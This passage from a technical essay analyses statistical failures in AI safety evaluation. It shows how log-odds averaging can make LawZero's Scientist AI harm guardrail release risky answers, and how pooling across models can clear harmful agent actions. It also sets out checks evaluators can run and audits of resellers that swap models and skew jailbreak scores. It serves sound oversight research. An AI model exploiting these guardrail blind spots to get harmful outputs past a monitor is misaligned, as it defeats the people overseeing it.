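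Bengio and colleagues prefer the worst-case rule when observations aren't independent, though they warn that finding the set of plausible theories is much harder than estimating the weights. They offer a bound based on the largest product for that setting too, but it divides the product by δ times the true theory's prior weight. In the bandit experiment at 95% confidence, this multiplies the product by 20,480, so the bound will usually be above 1 and therefore useless.

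### LawZero's comparison with abstention

LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal where Bengio is scientific director, is developing a different guardrail as part of a design called Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design's central component, a program trained to estimate the probability that a statement is true. The target is the Bayesian posterior, a mixture of causal models weighted by how well they explain a fixed dataset. The same program estimates whether releasing one of its answers would cause harm.

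LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates this with a user who asks whether a procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The program estimates a 55% chance that it would. The guardrail then estimates the probability of harm if the user receives that figure and if they receive no answer. Releasing the figure has a 30% chance of causing harm, so the system abstains.

The formal rule uses log-odds. The log-odds, or logit, of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at one half and goes to plus or minus infinity as p approaches 1 or 0. The guardrail calculates

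logit P(h | c, do(release)) − logit P(h | c, do(withhold)),

treats a negative result as zero, and withholds the answer if the result reaches a threshold. Here c is the context, which typically includes the question and may include earlier ones.

The do() notation means that deployment is set by intervention, while the context is conditioned on. A question about toxins may be evidence that the user is dangerous, which raises the probability of harm whether or not the answer is released. Only the difference between the two probabilities counts against releasing it. This is the right structure for a guardrail that judges proposals, provided the context includes everything the proposal reveals. If the rule conditioned on release instead, a release could count as evidence that an earlier check had found the question harmless, and so appear safer than it is.

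Bengio and colleagues explicitly require this separation. Setting the deployed answer may change the program's probabilities for future events but not for past ones, and the identity of the true causal model counts as past. The weights therefore stay the same whether the system releases or withholds the answer, as they do in the chosen-action probability. If the program meets this requirement, shifting weights can't cause a reversal.

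The comparison also avoids the problem of a fixed threshold on total risk, because an answer that leaves a high risk unchanged scores zero. But it assumes that silence is the cautious option. Bengio and colleagues say that situations where abstaining is risky need a separate analysis, and that a guardrail for an agent's actions needs a conservative default action to compare them with.

### How averaging shrinks log-odds

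Even with fixed weights, averaging over models can hide an effect that is large on the log-odds scale. Suppose two models have equal weight and releasing an answer triples the odds of harm in each.

| | Harm if withheld | Harm if released | Increase in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.10 |
| Model 2 | 0.90 | 0.964 | 1.10 |
| Mixture | 0.50 | 0.607 | 0.44 |

With a threshold of 1, the guardrail would withhold the answer if either model were known to be true. But the increase averaged over both models is only 0.44, so the guardrail releases the answer.

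The weights are one half in both columns, so there is no confounding. The increase in risk also averages correctly, since the mixture's 10.7 points is the mean of 15 in Model 1 and 6.4 in Model 2. The effect shrinks on the log-odds scale because averaging a low risk with a high one puts the result in the middle, where a given change in percentage points is a smaller change in log-odds than it is near 0 or 1.

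The shrinkage occurs whenever releasing an answer multiplies the odds by the same factor k > 1 in models with different starting risks. A starting risk of p then becomes

kp / (1 + (k − 1)p).

Plotted against p, this curve bends downward, so the average of several points on it lies below the curve. The mixture's final risk is therefore lower than multiplying its own odds by k would make it. In the table, tripling the mixture's starting odds would raise its risk from 0.50 to 0.75, but the mixture's actual final risk is only 0.607.

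If the factor differs between models, the same argument shows that the mixture's increase never exceeds the largest increase in any model. The guardrail can therefore miss an increase that passes the threshold in every model, but it can't raise an alarm when no model's increase passes it.

Measures that behave like this are called non-collapsible. Dong, Cai and Zhao point out in *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding* that such measures can make the association in a whole group differ from the association in its parts, even without confounding. They say that epidemiologists recognise the problem but philosophers are less familiar with it. With fixed weights, at least the sign cannot reverse.

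Adding a model that predicts a high risk of harm can make the guardrail more lenient. Suppose a single model puts the risk at 0.1% if the system withholds an answer, and releasing the answer triples the odds. The log-odds rise by 1.10, and the guardrail blocks the release. Now suppose the evaluator, as a precaution, gives 1% weight to a disaster model in which the risk is 90% without the answer, and releasing it again triples the odds. The mixture's risk rises from about 1.0% to 1.26%, so its log-odds rise by only 0.24, and the guardrail allows the release. Disaster models can distort the change in log-odds this way even when the action rates are the same in every model, whereas they distort the difference in risk only when those rates differ.

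Arguably, the mixture is right about the expected harm, and a threshold of 1 has no special meaning. An evaluator who cares only about expected harm should look at the 10.7 points and can ignore the log-odds. But log-odds are useful for rare disasters because they are sensitive to proportional increases in small risks. An increase from one in a million to three in a million counts as 1.10, although the difference in risk is almost nothing. Averaging over models with very different starting risks removes much of this sensitivity. Applying the threshold within each plausible model would restore it, but would also mean withholding more answers.

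The shrinkage also affects the paper's main safety result. Bengio and colleagues call a trained program dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of harm by more than a fixed amount, compared with never answering. They bound the probability that training produces such a program. Both log-odds come from the posterior, which averages over causal models, so a program could exceed the limit in every model and still not count as dangerous.

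An exact copy of the posterior would have the same problem, so better training can't remove it. Bengio and colleagues separately assume that the posterior itself stays within the limit over a whole deployment, and they warn that many individually acceptable answers might add up to a larger effect. But checking this assumption in log-odds computed from the mixture would repeat the error. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the safety argument as covering only the risk that the program develops hidden goals, not misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built on the program.

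### Causal predictions from associative data

Critics of Scientist AI have objected that it is meant to make causal predictions but learns from conditional probabilities, which only describe associations. They argue that without causal assumptions, a system that never acts can't work out what causes what, however much data it has.

In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio says that even infinite observational data can be consistent with several causal models if the data don't cover all possible interventions. He sees this as a reason to keep every model that the data haven't contradicted, whereas ordinary training might settle on one.

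The 2026 paper builds causal assumptions into the design, so the guardrail's probabilities are not meant to be purely associative. Each candidate model specifies which variables affect which, so it gives a definite prediction of what would happen if someone set a variable from outside. The models must also be consistent with the order of events in time. To teach the program the difference between observing a variable and setting it, Bengio and colleagues suggest training it on statements written with do() and on the results of small tests in which a prediction affects its own outcome.

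But even with causal assumptions, we can't use the data to choose between models that fit it equally well. Suppose the drainage system's valve opens on 25% of days, with floods on 30% of those days and 10% of the others. In one theory, opening the valve causes the extra floods. In another, heavy rain floods the street and also trips the sensor that opens the valve, and the valve has no effect on flooding. A log of valve openings and floods would look the same under both theories, so no amount of this data can change their relative weights.

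If these weights are equal, the chosen-action probability of a flood is 22.5% with the valve open and 12.5% with it shut. The difference is 10 points, compared with 20 in the first theory and zero in the second. In log-odds, the increase is 0.71, compared with 1.35 and zero. An evaluator could find out which theory is right by recording the rain or by opening the valve at random on some days. Without such evidence, the estimated effect depends on the prior.

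Deployment records may not supply that evidence. Bengio and colleagues allow later training runs to use these records as ordinary observations. But the guardrail withholds the answers it rates as most dangerous, so the records will never show what those answers would have done.

It is also uncertain whether a trained network would distinguish observation from intervention. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their formal language does not yet include do() queries, and leave adding them for later work. Xun's small transformers often predicted the wrong direction of effect when their input mixed observations with interventions, which gives some reason for concern.

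## Checks an evaluator can run

An evaluator can avoid most of these errors by recording which candidate model produced each result. Without that record, the evaluator can only put limits on how large the error might be.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose an evaluator has to decide whether the AI system may keep deleting files on the company's servers. A program draws Model 1 or Model 2 according to the model weights, sets up the disks and power supply that the model describes, and runs the AI system for one simulated day. It then records in one row of a results file whether a deletion occurred and whether an outage occurred. After many such days, the evaluator pools the rows, computes the difference in risk and writes a verdict.

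If the program writes a row without a column identifying the model, the evaluator can't tell which model the row belongs to. The server examples then lead to the following verdicts.

| What a deletion does in both models | Difference in the pooled rows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −24 points | A harmless action gets credit for preventing outages |
| Adds 10 points to the risk | −14 points | A harmful action looks protective |
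| Adds 10 points, in the masking example | 0 points | A harmful action is cleared |

If the models' outage rates in the first row were swapped, the evaluator would instead blame harmless deletions for 24 points of extra risk.

The five checks below run roughly from strongest to weakest.

### Report the effect in each model

The evaluator adds the missing column, computes the difference in risk separately for each candidate model, and prints these differences beside the average. In the second row of the table, the report would show +10 for Model 1 and +10 for Model 2 next to the pooled −14, so any reader could see that something was wrong. The separate differences also show when an action is harmful in one model and protective in another, which no average can show. Anyone who prefers a worst-case rule can find the largest effect among them.

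The number of runs limits this check. With 1,000 simulated days, the effect in Model 1 has a standard error of 2.8 points. In Model 2 the AI system deletes files on only 100 days, and the standard error is 5.6 points, so an effect of 10 points is hard to distinguish from chance. An evaluator with 100 candidate models would have ten days for each, which is far too few. If the AI system never acts in a model, the evaluator has no effect to report for that model.

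### Average with the same weights for every action

Both chosen-action probabilities use the original model weights, so the evaluator can subtract one from the other to get a single number. The difference is zero in the first row of the table and 35% − 25% = 10 percentage points in the second.

For scores that need rows of data instead of a table of risks, the evaluator can reweight the rows. Each row's weight is one divided by the probability of the AI system's action that day, in the model the row came from. A deletion counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times in Model 1 and 1/0.2 = 5 times in Model 2, so the 400 deletions from Model 1 and the 100 from Model 2 each count as 500. The outages among them count as 60 × 1.25 + 55 × 5 = 350 out of 1,000, which is 35% again.

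Rare actions make this check unreliable. If the AI system acts on one day in a hundred in some model, each of those days counts 100 times, and a few chance outages can dominate the result. The average also hides effects with opposite signs.

### Assign actions at random

An evaluator who can override the AI system can toss a coin to decide whether it deletes files. The pooled rows then give the right difference even if nobody recorded which model each row came from. With 1,000 tosses, the standard error is 2.9 points, about the same as for Model 1 alone in the first check. Unlike the first two checks, random assignment also removes confounding within a simulated model, such as a busy day that leads to both deletions and outages.

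The coin must have the same bias in every model. Deleting files at random on 80% of days in Model 1 and 20% in Model 2, to match what the AI system does there, would bring back the false dependence in full. In the example where deletions do nothing, the outage rates would be 18% and 42%.

Randomizing the actions also measures a slightly different effect. The AI system may delete files only when no program is using them, while deletions decided by a coin toss happen whether or not a program is using the file, so they may do more damage than the system's own. Outside a simulator, the evaluator would also have to be willing to cause that damage.

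### Shuffle actions within each model

An evaluator can use shuffling to estimate what score would arise if the action had no effect. The evaluator randomly reassigns the deletions among the rows within each candidate model, then recomputes the pooled score. Repeating this a thousand times gives a range of scores to compare with the real one. Because each model keeps its own numbers of deletions and outages, the shuffling preserves the between-model association.

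| Server example | Pooled difference | Average after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | −24 points | −24 points |
| Reversal | −14 points | −20.4 points |
| Masking | 0 points | −6.4 points |

In the first row, shuffling reproduces the whole score, so deletions account for none of it. In the reversal example, the real score is 6.4 points higher than the shuffled average, or about three standard deviations with 1,000 runs, which is good evidence that deletions do harm. Shuffling all the rows together would be a mistake because it would also destroy the between-model association and make −24 look like a real effect.

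This check works for any score, but the gap between the real and shuffled scores doesn't measure the size of the effect. Here the gap is 6.4 points, while the effect is 10 points. Extra care is needed with scores that have no sign, such as mutual information, because an effect can show up as a lower score than shuffling gives. In the reversal example, the mutual information is 0.017 bits, and it averages about 0.036 bits after shuffling. An evaluator who looked only for scores above the shuffled range would miss an effect that put the score below it.

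### Report the two parts separately

The easiest check is to split the covariance into its within-model and between-model parts and report both. In the masking example, an evaluator would report 0.016 and −0.016 alongside the total of zero.

The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, a standard test in medical statistics, assesses the within-model part. For each model, it subtracts the number of outages expected on days with a deletion, if deletions made no difference, from the number observed on those days. It then adds up the differences across models. In the reversal example, each model has 8 more of these outages than expected, and the test statistic is 8.8, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. In the example without an effect, the test statistic is zero, while the ordinary chi-squared statistic for the pooled rows is 69.

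The within-model part is still an average, so effects with opposite signs can cancel out. It is also close to zero if the AI system's behavior hardly varies within each model.

### A bound for missing labels

Sometimes the labels showing which model produced each entry no longer exist, for example because someone else pooled the log. Recording more variables may not help, since variables that behave differently in different models can remain associated whatever else the evaluator holds fixed. But the evaluator can still calculate how much the models would have to differ to produce the observed association.

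Epidemiologists have a formula for this, from Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*. It applies to the risk ratio, which is one risk divided by another. In the first server example, outages occur on 42% of days without a deletion and 18% of days with one, so the ratio is 42/18 = 2.33. The formula needs two numbers:

- r, the largest factor by which any model is more probable on days without a deletion than on days with one;
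- s, the largest factor by which the risk of an outage differs between models on days with the same action.

Differences between models can then explain a ratio of at most

r · s / (r + s − 1).

Model 2 has a probability of 80% on days without a deletion and 20% on days with one, so r is 4. Its outage rate is 50%, compared with 10% in Model 1, so s is 5. The bound is 20/8 = 2.5. Since this is above 2.33, differences between the models could account for the entire association, and in this example they do. The ratio would be exactly 2.5 if all the days without a deletion and a quarter of the days with one came from Model 2. The outage rates would be 50% on days without a deletion and 20% on days with one.

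If the bound is smaller than the observed ratio, some of the association must have another source. The true ratio, which the second check gives by using the same model weights for both actions, is at least the observed ratio divided by the bound. With r and s both equal to 2, the bound is 1.33, so for an observed ratio of 2.33 the true ratio would be at least 2.33/1.33 = 1.75.

An evaluator without labels won't know r and s. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, therefore propose reporting the E-value, the smallest value that r and s could both have and still explain the association away. For a risk ratio R above 1,

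E = R + √(R · (R − 1)).

Here the E-value is 2.33 + √(2.33 × 1.33), or about 4.1. They also recommend calculating an E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1. For 1,000 runs, the 95% interval starts at about 1.9, which gives an E-value of 3.2.

Whether an E-value of 4.1 is large depends on what differences are plausible. VanderWeele and Ding discuss a study in which formula-fed infants were 3.9 times as likely as breastfed infants to die of respiratory infections, which gives an E-value of 7.2. They consider the evidence for a causal effect reasonably strong because few unmeasured factors, such as smoking, are likely to be that influential. But an evaluator's candidate models may include one in which harm is a hundred times as likely as in another, so an E-value of 4.1 offers little reassurance.

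The action rates can be more informative, because the bound never exceeds r, however large s becomes. Suppose the evaluator knows that the AI system deletes files on 40% to 60% of days in every plausible model, and on 50% of days overall. Then r is at most (0.6/0.5)/(0.4/0.5) = 1.5, and the true ratio is at least 2.33/1.5 = 1.56, even if the evaluator knows nothing about the models' outage rates.

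An E-value can't show that an action is harmless. In the masking example, deletions raise the average risk from 13.3% to 23.3%, a ratio of 1.75, but the observed ratio is 1, so the E-value is also 1. VanderWeele and Ding suggest asking instead how much confounding could hide an effect large enough to matter. In this example, values of about 2.9 for both r and s would be enough to hide the effect.

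The E-value measures only what confounding could do, and it leaves out errors in measurement and data selection. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, concede that researchers sometimes misuse it, but they add that the usual alternative is worse. In a sample of 69 papers from the same journals that didn't report E-values, 52 apparently did not discuss unmeasured confounding. *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) offers a different bound that is sometimes tighter, but it too depends on two values the evaluator has to supply.

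### Several AI systems behind one name

Evaluators usually reach a commercial AI system through an online service, which may not always run the system it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a provider that sends some requests to the advertised system and the rest to a cheaper one. The evaluator's log then mixes answers from both systems. If the cheaper system uses a certain tool more often and also makes more mistakes, tool use will appear to cause mistakes.

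Audits have found such substitution, though how often depends heavily on the market. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied unofficial resellers of access to well-known AI systems, often in countries where the official service is unavailable. They found 17 such services in use in 187 academic papers. They then tested 24 endpoints, each offering one AI system from one reseller, by trying to identify the system from its answers. Eleven endpoints failed the test. On endpoints with known systems, the method wrongly flagged 3% of honest results and missed 5% of substitutions.

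These resellers also changed the results of safety tests. For one kind of attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the official service scored 0.90 for harmfulness and the resellers about 0.67. For an attack on GPT-5 mini, one reseller scored 0.04 and the official service 0.02. An evaluator who used these resellers could therefore have found the named system either safer or more dangerous than it was. According to the paper, score differences alone don't prove substitution, because an unstable service could also produce them.

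*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared 28 endpoints on six reselling platforms with the official versions, using obscure facts that each AI system consistently recalls or misremembers, and found that seven didn't match. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) found a much lower rate of mismatches on OpenRouter, a better-documented gateway to many providers. It audited 96 endpoints by asking for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a sound", and 92 matched the advertised system. Of the other four, one was consistent with the right system running without its reasoning mode, and two remained unexplained.

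The fourth endpoint was listed as Llama 4 Maverick but answered like Gemma 4, another company's model, and identified itself as Gemma 4 in two of three replies. The provider told Parikh that it was serving the official version of Llama 4 Maverick, but did not address the billing records, which matched Gemma 4. When Parikh requested Llama 4 Maverick ten times without choosing a provider, four of the calls had the same billing pattern as this endpoint. An evaluator who requested the model this way would have collected replies from two AI systems under one name.

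Small shares are much harder to detect. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from an AI system with answers from a compressed version of it. When the compressed version supplied 20% of the answers, a statistical test on the text flagged the mixture no more often than chance. Later methods do better when the substitute is a different system. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask for random numbers, which AI systems pick in characteristic ways. Across pairs of systems different enough to test, they detected a 30% share of substituted answers 85% of the time on average. But their method also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers offering the same system, which they attribute to differences in compression and software. *API-TAIL* (2026) warns that an audit based on a single reference copy can mistake such legitimate choices for substitution.

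A service can also change over time. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a way to use the probabilities an AI system assigns to its own words to detect changes as small as a single step of further training. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter returned those probabilities.

The first two checks require knowing which model produced each answer, and detecting a mixture doesn't reveal that. The simplest remedy is to choose one provider and switch off automatic rerouting, as Parikh did in the audit. Billing records may also help. For the same question, the suspicious endpoint charged for 20 units of text while genuine Llama 4 Maverick endpoints charged for 15, so an evaluator could have sorted the answers by price and computed the effect in each group. This fails if both systems count text in the same way, as two versions from one developer often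 do.

These audits compare services with each other. They don't test whether an action's association with harm changes sign when the answers are separated by system, so none of them shows that a published safety evaluation contains such a reversal.

### Errors that survive every check

If a candidate model itself contains a confounded risk, all five checks will repeat the error. Suppose someone builds a model from an old log that doesn't record how busy the servers were. Half of the days were busy and half were quiet, with outages on 40% of busy days and 10% of quiet ones. Deletions had no effect, but the AI system deleted files on 75% of busy days and 25% of quiet ones. The log therefore shows outages on 32.5% of days with a deletion and 17.5% of days without one. A model built from these two figures includes an effect of 15 points. Deciding deletions by coin toss in the simulator will also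 give 15 points, because the simulator takes its risks from the model. Only coin tosses on the real servers, or a record of how busy they were, would reveal the mistake.

The checks also can't correct for a true model that is missing from the list, and the audits have the same weakness. Parikh's method matches an unfamiliar AI system to its nearest known relative. To estimate the share of requests that go to an unknown substitute, Fang and colleagues have to assume that the substitute is one of the systems they have already tested.

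A real log may at least show that the mixture lacks an accurate model. In the first server example, the mixture predicts an outage with probability 30%. Suppose the real servers have 300 outages in 1,000 days. This matches the mixture's prediction, but Model 1 predicted about 100 outages and Model 2 about 500, so both are almost certainly false. An evaluator who only updated the model weights on the number of outages wouldn't notice this. The odds would favor Model 2 by about 10³¹ to one, but only because Model 1 fits the log even worse.
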